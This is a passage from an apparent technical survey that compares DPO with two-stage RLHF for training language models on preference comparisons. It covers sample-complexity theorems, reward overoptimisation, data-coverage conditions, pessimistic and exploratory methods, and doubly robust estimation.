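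Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model gives θ ≈ −0.05 in this example, which raises the expected reward to about 1.017. It uses the same one-parameter policy as DPO but chooses θ to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty. Once the reward model has learned all three rewards, the number of times each pair appears doesn't affect θ.

If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO's θ becomes positive only when comparisons of responses 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the dataset. If pairs were drawn independently from this reference policy, all three would be equally common. θ would then be about −0.043, close to the RLHF value, and DPO would do almost as well as RLHF. The example proves that DPO can make a policy worse even with perfect labels, but only with an unusual mixture of pairs. Developers who train on a public dataset don't control that mixture, and they rarely know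 which differences their policy can't express.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues base their proposed repair on the observation that many reward functions lead RLHF to the same policy. In their example, near θ = 0, the effect of changing θ on the expected reward depends only on the difference between the rewards of responses 1 and 2. RLHF therefore returns the same policy for rewards of (1, 2, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which differ by (1.5, 1.5, 0). The second set closely approximates the implicit reward of the policy with θ = −0.05, so DPO can express it.

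AuxDPO gives DPO the freedom to ignore such differences. It adds an auxiliary score δ(y) to each response's implicit reward and fits δ together with the policy. To stop δ from taking over the job of the policy, it requires that

E[δ(y) ∇ log π_ref(y)] = 0,

where y comes from the reference policy and the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. This condition restricts δ to changes in the reward that would leave the RLHF policy where it is. In the example it forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same auxiliary score. The difference between those two responses can then come only from θ, so 2βθ has to equal −1 and θ is −0.05. An auxiliary score of 1.5 for both responses accounts for the remaining differences. All three rows of the table now fit exactly, and the counts stop mattering. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO recovers the RLHF policy to any desired accuracy if β is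 large enough, meaning that the policy stays close to the reference.

For a language model, AuxDPO uses two auxiliary scores per comparison and replaces the exact condition with a penalty of strength λ. The theory relies on having more possible responses than parameters, which leaves δ room to vary, but a training set contains far fewer responses than the network has parameters. Unless the responses' gradients are linearly dependent, only zero scores satisfy the condition exactly on the training set, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. Any benefit then depends on λ being small enough to let the scores move away from zero.

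Gopalan and colleagues still found gains from AuxDPO in tests. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and two smaller models on either UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or part of the benchmark they later tested on. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro itself, with the correct answer as the preferred response, raised it to 46.6%, 47.2% and 52.0% respectively. A second test measured how often each model favoured the chosen response over the rejected one. AuxDPO improved this rate more than the other methods did in eleven of twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and IPO produced the largest improvement in the other.

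Neither comparison includes two-stage RLHF, so only the theory supports the claim that AuxDPO matches it. MMLU-Pro also scores answers for correctness, which is a narrower target than people's preferences.

### Why the policy has more to learn

The simplest setting treats a whole response as a single choice and makes both the reward and the log-probabilities linear in the same features. The reward model and the policy then have the same unknown parameters, and Shi and colleagues note that DPO and two-stage RLHF need the same number of comparisons.

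A language model, however, chooses one token at a time. For each token, the best policy satisfies

π*(next token) ∝ π_ref(next token) exp(q/β),

where all probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. For the last token, q is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token, q is β log E[exp(q'/β)], where q' is the value of the token after it and the expectation is over the reference policy's choice of that token. Reinforcement-learning researchers call functions like q value functions. This one measures how promising a partial response is, given how the reference policy would continue it.

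Suppose that annotators care only about whether an answer includes a citation, so the reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let β = 1. The reference policy adds a citation 90% of the time after one opening and 10% of the time after another. The values of the two openings are log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93 and log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16. The best policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first opening against the second by e^0.78, or about 2.2, although annotators have no preference between openings as such. The reward model only has to detect citations, but the policy also has to reflect which openings tend to lead to them. DPO has to learn this from the comparisons. RLHF can learn it in its second stage by generating responses and scoring them, which takes computation but no further labels.

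Swamy and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea to resolve their puzzle. Many problems have what they call a generation-verification gap, where a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In such problems, a simple reward function can have a complicated optimal policy. If training finds simple reward functions more readily, the reward model needs fewer comparisons to approximate the true reward, even when it has the same architecture as the policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO lacks this restriction and can learn a policy that fits the labels but corresponds to no simple reward. The information-theoretic argument still holds, since the reward model adds no information to the data, but an estimator with finite data also benefits from restricting its search to policies that are likely to be good.

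### How large the statistical advantage is

Shi and colleagues prove that the difference can exist, using a task in which every response has two tokens. The reward depends on d features of the first token, of which only k matter, plus a simple term for the second token. Both classes are adequate, and the proof assumes the second token's parameters are known. They measure the average squared error in the estimated reward differences across the dataset's n comparisons.

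A reward model restricted to at most k features (the ℓ0-constrained estimator) has an error of order k log d / n. DPO's error is of order d / n, and no other way of fitting the policy's parameters can improve on that rate once n is large enough. The reward has only k non-zero weights, but the value function mixes it with the reference policy's behaviour, so nearly all the policy's weights are non-zero and DPO must estimate them all.

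The theorem's practical implications are modest. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which effective reward models used between 4.2% and 7.5% of their features. A 7-billion-parameter model typically has d = 4,096 features, so k would lie between about 170 and 310, and the ratio of d to k log d between 2.9 and 1.6. A saving of that size would matter to anyone paying for labels, but the rates leave out unknown constants that could enlarge or cancel it.

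The lower bound for DPO also applies only when n is at least of order d², or about 17 million comparisons at d = 4,096, far more than InstructGPT's labellers provided. Computing the ℓ0-constrained estimator requires finding the best subset of k features, which is computationally hard. The practical substitute, ℓ1 regularisation, penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is only of order √(k log d / n). Once n exceeds d², this is larger than d / n, so the theorem doesn't establish that the ℓ1 estimator has any advantage over DPO. Ordinary reward models use neither the ℓ0 constraint nor the ℓ1 penalty. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens, though they expect the intuition to carry over.

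They also translate the result into suboptimality gaps. With the ℓ0-constrained estimator, RLHF's gap is at most of order √(dk log d / n), while DPO's is at least of order d² / n. DPO's lower bound falls faster as n grows, so the proof guarantees RLHF an advantage only within a range of sample sizes. At d = 4,096, this range starts at about 17 million comparisons and ends between 27 and 48 million, again ignoring constants. RLHF may well be ahead outside this range, but the theorem doesn't show that.

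An earlier analysis gives a similar pair of rates. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, treat each response as a single choice, with a reward that is linear in d_R features and log-probabilities that are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Leaving aside a term for the effect of the KL penalty, they find suboptimality gaps of order

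- √(d_R / n) for RLHF, and
- d_P / (βn) for DPO.

If d_R and d_P both equal d, the two rates cross at n = d/β². With d = 4,096 and β = 0.1, that is about 410,000 comparisons. RLHF has the better rate below this number, and DPO has the better rate above it. A developer can also tune β to the sample size. Nika and colleagues measure the gap in expected reward without the penalty, so a large β lowers DPO's reward by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, while a small β increases the estimation error. The best β is of order √(d_P / n), which makes DPO's gap of order √(d_P / n) too. Both methods' gaps then shrink at the same rate as n grows, and RLHF's is smaller if the reward has fewer features than the policy.

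When the features are the same, the crossing point doesn't reflect a real difference between the two methods. DPO and reward modelling are then the same logistic regression, apart from any limits on the size of the parameters, so DPO and two-stage RLHF return the same policy from any dataset. The different rates must come from the assumptions and worst cases in the proofs. The dependence on d_R and d_P is more informative, because it agrees with the argument that rewards are often simpler than policies.

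Nika and colleagues also consider the case where no linear function reproduces the true reward. If the best linear approximation is off by at most ε, RLHF's bound grows by 2ε, regardless of dataset size. DPO's additional error can shrink towards zero if β falls in proportion to 1/√n and the policy class still contains the best policy. This result is a finite-sample counterpart of the case in which Shi and colleagues find that DPO outperforms RLHF.

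### Controlled experiments

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using the online version of DPO. The prompts and comparisons came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how well each policy did. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of the network's layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

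RLHF did better with a perfect reward model and a weakened policy, while DPO did better with a weakened reward model and a full policy. When they weakened both, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to an overly limited reward model. They also multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4 with neither weakened, and online DPO fell further behind RLHF as the scale grew. Their theory also predicts this, because online DPO's loss approximates J less closely when rewards are large.

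These results confirm that the mechanisms operate in a real network. They don't show which mechanism dominates in ordinary training, because the researchers created each condition on purpose. Giving RLHF the true reward, for example, removes the error its first stage would normally introduce.

In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues tested the effect of limited data more directly. They fitted a reward model and a DPO policy, both starting from the same fine-tuned network, to between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. They did this once with labels of which response was better and once with labels of which was safer. The explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label as the number of comparisons fell. This is the same pattern as in the sparse-reward theorem, but it appeared without any sparsity constraint and at a sample size that developers might have. The experiment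 did not compare the policies that would result from these rewards.

Swamy and colleagues designed their experiments to find out why RLHF beats DPO when their own theorem implies that it shouldn't. They trained Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. Comparisons of PPO and DPO usually change both the optimiser and the data, so Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss in both arms. In the online arm, a reward model labelled pairs of fresh responses, and the policy learned from those labels. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, was trained on the same comparisons, and had only one additional linear layer.

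They report evidence against three explanations:

- that online training simply keeps the policy closer to the reference,
- that fresh samples make the optimisation itself easier, and
- that a reward model can learn from a wider range of data than a policy can.

The generation-verification gap was the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, though the others may also contribute. Shi and colleagues interpret the runs on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia as also supporting the view that online DPO can't make up for a policy class that is too small. All of this evidence comes from one task and one family of small models, but researchers can test the generation-verification hypothesis elsewhere. If it is right, RLHF's advantage should shrink on tasks where writing a good answer is no harder than recognising one.

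### Head-to-head comparisons on larger models

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest direct comparisons in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and trained it with each method on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each. DPO and the PPO reward model used the same comparisons, and PPO generated responses to prompts from the same dataset. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 56.8.

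| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with 6.3 points between the best and the worst for either method. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from better preference comparisons than from paying for PPO's extra computation.

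The difference between PPO and DPO was larger on some skills than on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Scores for factual knowledge and instruction following were nearly the same for both methods. Models trained with PPO were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which Ivison and colleagues suggest as a cause of the gain in reasoning. The preference data may contain few worked solutions, whereas PPO can sample them and then reinforce them. The gain would then come from fresh samples, so these results don't isolate the benefit of having a reward model.

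A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark does not always produce a better policy. In a further experiment, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a mixture of datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone. Its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 from the weaker reward model. Enlarging the UltraFeedback reward model to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but its overall average only to 62.8. The reward model matters for how well it scores the responses the policy produces during training, and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a poor guide to that.

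Shi and colleagues fit other published comparisons into their four cases. They cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), which found that RLHF with a perfect reward signal beat DPO on safety and programming tasks using Llama models. Xu and colleagues also got PPO to outperform DPO consistently, but needed large batches and other adjustments to the algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues, however, had reported that DPO beat PPO in their original experiments. Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model in those experiments was weak, since it started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes over the data. Their interpretation is consistent with the theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and nobody measured whether the reward model class contained the true reward or the policy class contained the best policy.

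Leading developers have tended to use reinforcement learning. In March 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that the most capable models were almost always trained in two stages, and that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also learned from their own samples. Reasoning models are weak evidence on how best to use human comparisons, though, because many of their training tasks don't need a preference model.

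## What the data must cover

DPO and two-stage RLHF both learn from comparisons among a limited set of responses, but the policies they produce can favour responses that annotators never saw. A reward estimate can be accurate on average across the dataset but badly wrong about the responses the new policy gives most often.

### Why maximisation finds overestimated scores

Suppose annotators compare each of 20 responses with the same baseline answer four times, and all 20 are exactly as good as the baseline. Each response has a 5/16 chance of winning at least three of its four comparisons. The chance that at least one response does so is above 99.9%, and the chance that at least one wins all four is 72%. The win rates are correct on average, but the response with the highest win rate is almost certainly overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse. Optimising a policy against a reward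 model has the same effect on a larger scale, because the search covers far more than 20 responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case. Let the estimated reward be the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero, where both are normally distributed with variances V and W. If the average true reward is m, a response with an estimated reward of s has an expected true reward of

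m + (s − m) · V/(V + W).

When V = W, half of the apparent improvement is real. The true reward still rises with the estimate, so further optimisation always helps a little under this model. If the true reward eventually falls, the errors must be of another kind, such as ones that grow as the policy moves away from the responses in the data.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

Reward overoptimisation occurs when the true reward falls while the estimated reward keeps rising. Measuring it with human judgements would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised against them. Because the large model could score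 any response, they could track the "true" reward throughout.

They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses. Let d be the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref). The increase in true reward followed

- d(a − b log d) for PPO, and
- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling,

where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), so halving b doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

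Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation. One pass over four times as many comparisons worked much better than four passes over the same set, which were no better than one. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not change the true reward at a given distance from the reference policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

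DPO and similar methods overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for response length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

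Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can raise the expected reward by more than

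σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum is the limit set by the data. M comparisons contain at most 2M distinct responses, about 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of N normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the average. The first term limits how far a policy can move towards good responses while staying close to the reference. If p = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the data limit from 3.26σ to 3.90σ, and the largest useful KL divergence rises from 5.3 to only 7.6.

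In their experiments, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 labels supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The experiments show steeply diminishing returns to data but don't establish the exact curve. They also test the theoretical model's assumptions only loosely. If rewards were independent, comparisons would provide no information about new responses, yet the reward models improved answers to 128 prompts absent from training.

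The proof that methods can get close to this ceiling uses each response's expected true reward, given all the comparisons, as its score. With this score, the true reward levels off as optimisation increases, but on average it never falls. Unlike a maximum likelihood estimate, the score stays close to the overall mean when there is little evidence about a response.

### Pessimistic estimates

Suppose annotators compare response A with a baseline 100 times, and A wins 60. They compare response B with the same baseline only four times, and B wins three.

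| Response | Wins | Estimated log-odds | Standard error | Estimate minus one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 0.405 | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1.099 | 1.155 | −0.056 |

The plain estimate favours B, but subtracting one standard error from each estimate favours A, because B's lead rests on four comparisons. Under this approach, which researchers call pessimism, the developer chooses the response whose value has the highest plausible lower bound. B may really be better, in which case the developer has chosen the worse response. But with 20 responses like B, some would have records this good by luck alone, and the plain estimate would pick one of those.

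Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the difference can be decisive. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is linear in d known features. When the reward is fitted by maximum likelihood, its root-mean-square error in reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons.

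That average can be small even when the error for one response is large. If a response appears in one of 10,000 comparisons, an error of 2 in its reward adds only 4/10,000 to the mean squared error, but a policy that maximises the estimated reward may choose that response every time. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, for every n above 1. The pessimistic version's gap shrinks as 1/√n on the same problem. The problem is a worst case, and maximum likelihood would eventually learn all four rewards if every response appeared in a fixed share of the comparisons.

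Their pessimistic method subtracts an uncertainty term from each policy's estimated reward and picks the policy with the highest result. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected reward falls below the best policy's by at most

C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖.

The first factor measures how precisely n comparisons determine d weights:

- C is a constant, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.
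- B is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, and L is the largest length of a feature vector.
- γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) is the slope of the logistic curve at LB. It falls from 0.25 when LB is near zero to 0.007 when LB = 5, because annotators nearly always agree when rewards are far apart, and such labels say little about how far apart they are.
- λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix Σ + λI invertible.

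The second factor measures coverage. Each comparison gives a difference between the feature vectors of its two responses, and Σ is the average outer product of these differences with themselves, so it is large in directions that the comparisons test often. φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, and v is a reference point that the developer chooses, such as the features of a common response. The factor is large if the best policy differs from v in directions that the comparisons rarely test.

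With the baseline as v and λ near zero, this factor is √(104/100) = 1.02 for A and √(104/4) = 5.10 for B. Only the best response's factor enters the bound, so if A is best, having little data about B does not weaken the bound. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on coverage, d and n by more than a constant factor.

The same analysis covers rankings of several responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives a consistent estimate, but maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking gives one with smaller variance in large samples.

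Large networks don't provide a reliable Σ, so developers can't apply this method to them directly. The cautious reward fitting that Chi and colleagues describe follows the same principle. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is also a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### Three coverage conditions

Suppose the reference policy generated the responses that annotators compared. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the factor by which a new policy multiplies a response's probability, and let e be the error in the estimated reward, ignoring any part that depends only on the prompt. The expected error under the new policy is the average of z·e under the reference. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most

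√C(π) · √(average of e² under the reference), where C(π) = the average of z under π.

The running example's best policy changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179, so its C(π) is 1.75. Its expected reward can therefore be off by at most 1.32 times the typical error in the data. For a policy that always answers A, C(π) is 5 and the factor is 2.24.

Theorems differ in which policies need to have small ratios.

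| Condition | Policies that the data must cover | Largest z in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Every policy | 5.0 |
| Local coverage | Every policy as close to the reference as the best one (KL ≤ 0.32) | 2.8 |
| Single-policy coverage | The best policy only | 2.6 |

Global coverage requires every possible response to have a reasonable probability under the reference policy, because there is a policy that always outputs the least likely one. The conditions barely differ when there are only three possible responses, but they differ enormously for language models because a long response can easily have a probability below e^(−100).

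Ye, Xiong and colleagues doubt that even the weakest condition holds in practice (*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, 2024). They cite published training runs in which the average ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, one of which had generated training data for the other. They conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to learn the best policy.

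This argument treats every response as separate. Zhu and colleagues' coverage factor instead depends on features, so a response that nobody sampled can be well covered if its features resemble those of sampled responses. Given the ratios, developers can't rely on sampling alone and need the reward model to generalise.

### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF. "Online data" means the new responses that RLHF generates and scores in its second stage, not further human labels.

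DPO can fit comparisons of A and B perfectly while moving most of the probability to C (see the discussion of likelihood displacement). In Song and colleagues' counterexample, the reference policy never produces C. If the implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.1 too low and β = 0.1, each probability is e^(−1) times what it should be, and C receives the remaining 0.63. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so J(π) is minus infinity.

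A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the loss is finite but still large. If C's reference probability is e^(−100), the penalty for giving it probability 0.63 is about 6.3, while the best and worst rewards in the running example differ by only 2. The theorem shows that such policies are compatible with accurate learning on the data, but not how often training produces them.

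RLHF avoids the problem by computing the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained policy can gain at most 2R in estimated reward over the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is therefore at most 2R/β, because beyond that the penalty would exceed the gain and the policy would do worse than the reference. The data need to cover only policies within that limit. Song and colleagues bound the gap by a constant times C_local √ε for RLHF and C_global √ε for DPO, where ε is the mean squared reward error on the data, and C_local and C_global are the largest ratios z that their respective coverage conditions allow.

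The result depends on bounded scores, which developers often enforce by clipping or normalising. An unbounded reward model could give C an arbitrarily high score, and RLHF would then fail as well. Local coverage can also be poor. Song and colleagues note that, within a KL divergence of κ, the ratio for a response can reach e^(κ/π(y|x)). If κ = 4 and the policy gives a response half the time, the ratio can reach about 3,000.

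A proposed remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it on fresh responses from the model, which need neither labels nor a reward model. HyPO was tested on Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO's win rates were still below those reported for PPO, so controlling the KL divergence seems to account for only part of RLHF's advantage.

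Generalisation can also make up for missing responses. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, equally likely under the reference policy, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose annotators compare only the second and third, and the second's reward is 1 higher. The features change by the same amount from the second response to the first as from the third to the second, so a linear model infers that the first response's reward is higher by another 1. At β = 1, DPO moves the probabilities from one third each to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so both responses in the data lose probability to one that nobody compared. This is correct if the reward is linear in these features. Otherwise, DPO makes the same kind of mistake as in the earlier example of apologies.

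### A stronger penalty than KL

Even with fresh samples, the KL penalty may be too weak to act as pessimism. The KL divergence is the average of log z under the new policy, while the bound on the reward error depends on C(π), the average of z itself. A response with z = e^25 and probability p under the new policy adds 25p to the KL divergence but about 72 billion × p to C(π). A policy can therefore have a moderate KL divergence and still rely heavily on responses whose rewards are unknown.

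Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty on the χ²-divergence, which equals C(π) − 1 up to a constant factor. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Under the combined χ² and KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels the prompt term, as in DPO. The new loss therefore uses the link function z + log z wherever DPO uses log z. The log term keeps every probability above zero, so the formula holds for every response.

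Suppose a common response has a reference probability of 0.999 and a rare one has 0.001. Both have a true reward of 0, but the estimated reward of the rare one is 10. At β = 1, the KL penalty alone gives the rare response a probability of 0.96. The combined penalty gives it 0.009, because z now grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If the rare response's true reward were 10, χPO would miss nearly all of the gain, though a developer could recover some of it by lowering β.

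Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy it has to match, not every policy it might choose. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry labels, bounded rewards and response pairs sampled from the reference policy. They also prove that no method can achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage when preferences don't follow a reward function.

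They also examine a simpler proposal that adds an imitation term to DPO to raise the probability of the reference policy's responses. This is also a form of pessimism. DPO's formula sets the reward equal to β log z + β log Z, where β log Z is the value of the best policy. If the rewards on the reference responses are fixed, raising log z on those responses lowers β log Z. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the imitation term therefore favours those that imply a lower best value. Earlier proofs that this works required a convex policy class, one that contains the average of any two of its policies. Neural networks don't satisfy this requirement, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it.

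### When errors are small

The KL penalty is weak protection against large errors, but it makes small ones cheap. The first section showed that the gap in J(π) is β KL(π ‖ π*). If the policy is optimal for a reward estimate with a small error e, this is approximately

Var(e)/(2β),

where the variance is over responses from the best policy. The gap depends on the square of the error. In the running example with β = 1, overrating A by 0.2 costs 0.0049, while overrating it by 0.1 costs 0.0012.

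Estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√n, so this gap shrinks as 1/n. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the policy from one response to another, and the worst-case gap shrinks only as 1/√n. Nika and colleagues prove a rate of d_P/(βn) for DPO, which has the same 1/n form as the faster rate. The algebra here also applies to two-stage RLHF.

The faster rate still depends on coverage, because it requires errors that are small compared with β on every response that the best policy gives often. It also applies to J, which penalizes distance from the reference regardless of its effect on true reward. As with Nika and colleagues' rate, the advantage disappears for a developer who cares only about true reward and tunes β to the sample size.

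### Gathering new comparisons

All the methods so far learn from a fixed set of human labels. Iterative DPO, which Raheja and Pochhi trace to Xiong and colleagues, adds new labels in repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy answers new prompts, annotators or a labelling model compare the answers, and DPO trains the policy on the enlarged dataset. This corrects overestimates, because the policy produces the responses it overrates, and those responses are then compared in the next round. If B won three of its four comparisons by luck, a policy that favoured B would produce it often, and the new comparisons would soon provide evidence against B.

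Underestimates are harder to correct. Suppose B had lost three of its four comparisons with the baseline. Its estimated log-odds would be −1.099, so the policy would produce B less often and B would receive fewer labels, even if it were the best response. Exploratory methods therefore add uncertainty to the estimate, whereas pessimistic methods subtract it. Adding two standard errors gives 1.21 for B and 0.81 for A, so the next comparison should involve B. In a small problem, the KL penalty would keep B's probability high enough for B to reappear by chance, but a language model may never produce a good response with probability e^(−50).

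Ye and colleagues analyse a version in which each round uses one policy that aims to win and another chosen to make the comparisons informative. They replace the coverage condition with a limit on the eluder coefficient, which measures the complexity of the preference model. In each round, the coefficient compares the largest possible error on the new responses with the error on all earlier ones. If the preference model is simple enough, large errors can't continue for long, because each one supplies data that rule out many wrong models. The theory assumes that the candidate models include the true one. It also assumes that the learner can calculate its uncertainty and solve for the best policy exactly, which nobody can do for a large language model.

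Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) is easier to implement. It adds one term to iterative DPO, the imitation term from the pessimistic proposal with its sign reversed. Lowering the probability of the reference responses favours policies that imply a higher best value, which pushes the learner to try responses it knows less about. Huang and colleagues note that XPO has guarantees for general policy classes, without the convexity condition that the pessimistic proposal needs.

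*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO, 2024) reports preliminary experiments with a version of Llama 3 8B. XPO outperformed iterative DPO on chat benchmarks and on most academic ones. It performed about as well as a model trained with four times as much data. That model's developers had paired the best and worst of eight responses, while XPO used only two. A preference model supplied all the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how many human judgements exploration would save.

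## Correcting for wrong models and noisy labels

Good coverage removes one source of error, but two others can remain no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. The preference model may have the wrong form, and some labels may be wrong. Statisticians have corrections for both. The correction for wrong models comes from medical research, where researchers also use data collected under one policy to estimate what would happen under another.

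### Double robustness in causal inference

Suppose researchers want to know what share of patients would recover if everyone took a drug. Half the patients are severely ill. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill, of whom 50% recover, and to 20% of the others, of whom 90% recover. If everyone took the drug, 70% would recover. Among the patients who take it, only 58% recover, because most of them are severely ill.

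The researchers can fix this in two standard ways. They can fit an outcome model, which predicts each patient's chance of recovery with the drug, and average its predictions over all patients. Or they can estimate the propensity score, a patient's probability of receiving the drug, and weight each treated patient by the inverse of that score. Each approach fails if its model is wrong.

A doubly robust estimator starts with the average prediction and adds the weighted average of the prediction errors. Suppose the outcome model predicts 60% for everyone, which is 10 points too high for the severely ill and 30 points too low for the rest. The weights make each group count as half the patients, so the correction is half of 30 minus half of 10, or 10 points, which brings the estimate back to 70%. If the outcome model had been right, its errors would have averaged zero within each group, so even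 wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

In language model alignment, the response corresponds to the treatment in causal inference, the reference policy to the propensity score, and the reward or preference model to the outcome model.

### Texts with numerical scores

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) used this technique to train language models on texts that readers had scored one at a time. Such scores can mislead because readers choose what to read. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to write hateful posts. Assigning texts to readers at random, as crowdsourcing projects do, breaks the link between who readers are and what they read.

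Lin and colleagues' basic method, causal preference optimisation, weights each score by the probability that the language model would write the text, divided by the probability that the experiment would show it. The doubly robust version subtracts an outcome model's prediction from each score before weighting. It then adds back the average prediction over texts sampled from a fixed language model, reweighted to match the model in training. They prove that the result is unbiased if either the experiment's probabilities or the outcome model is correct. Experimenters know those probabilities, so they can fit the outcome model to larger, non-random datasets without introducing bias.

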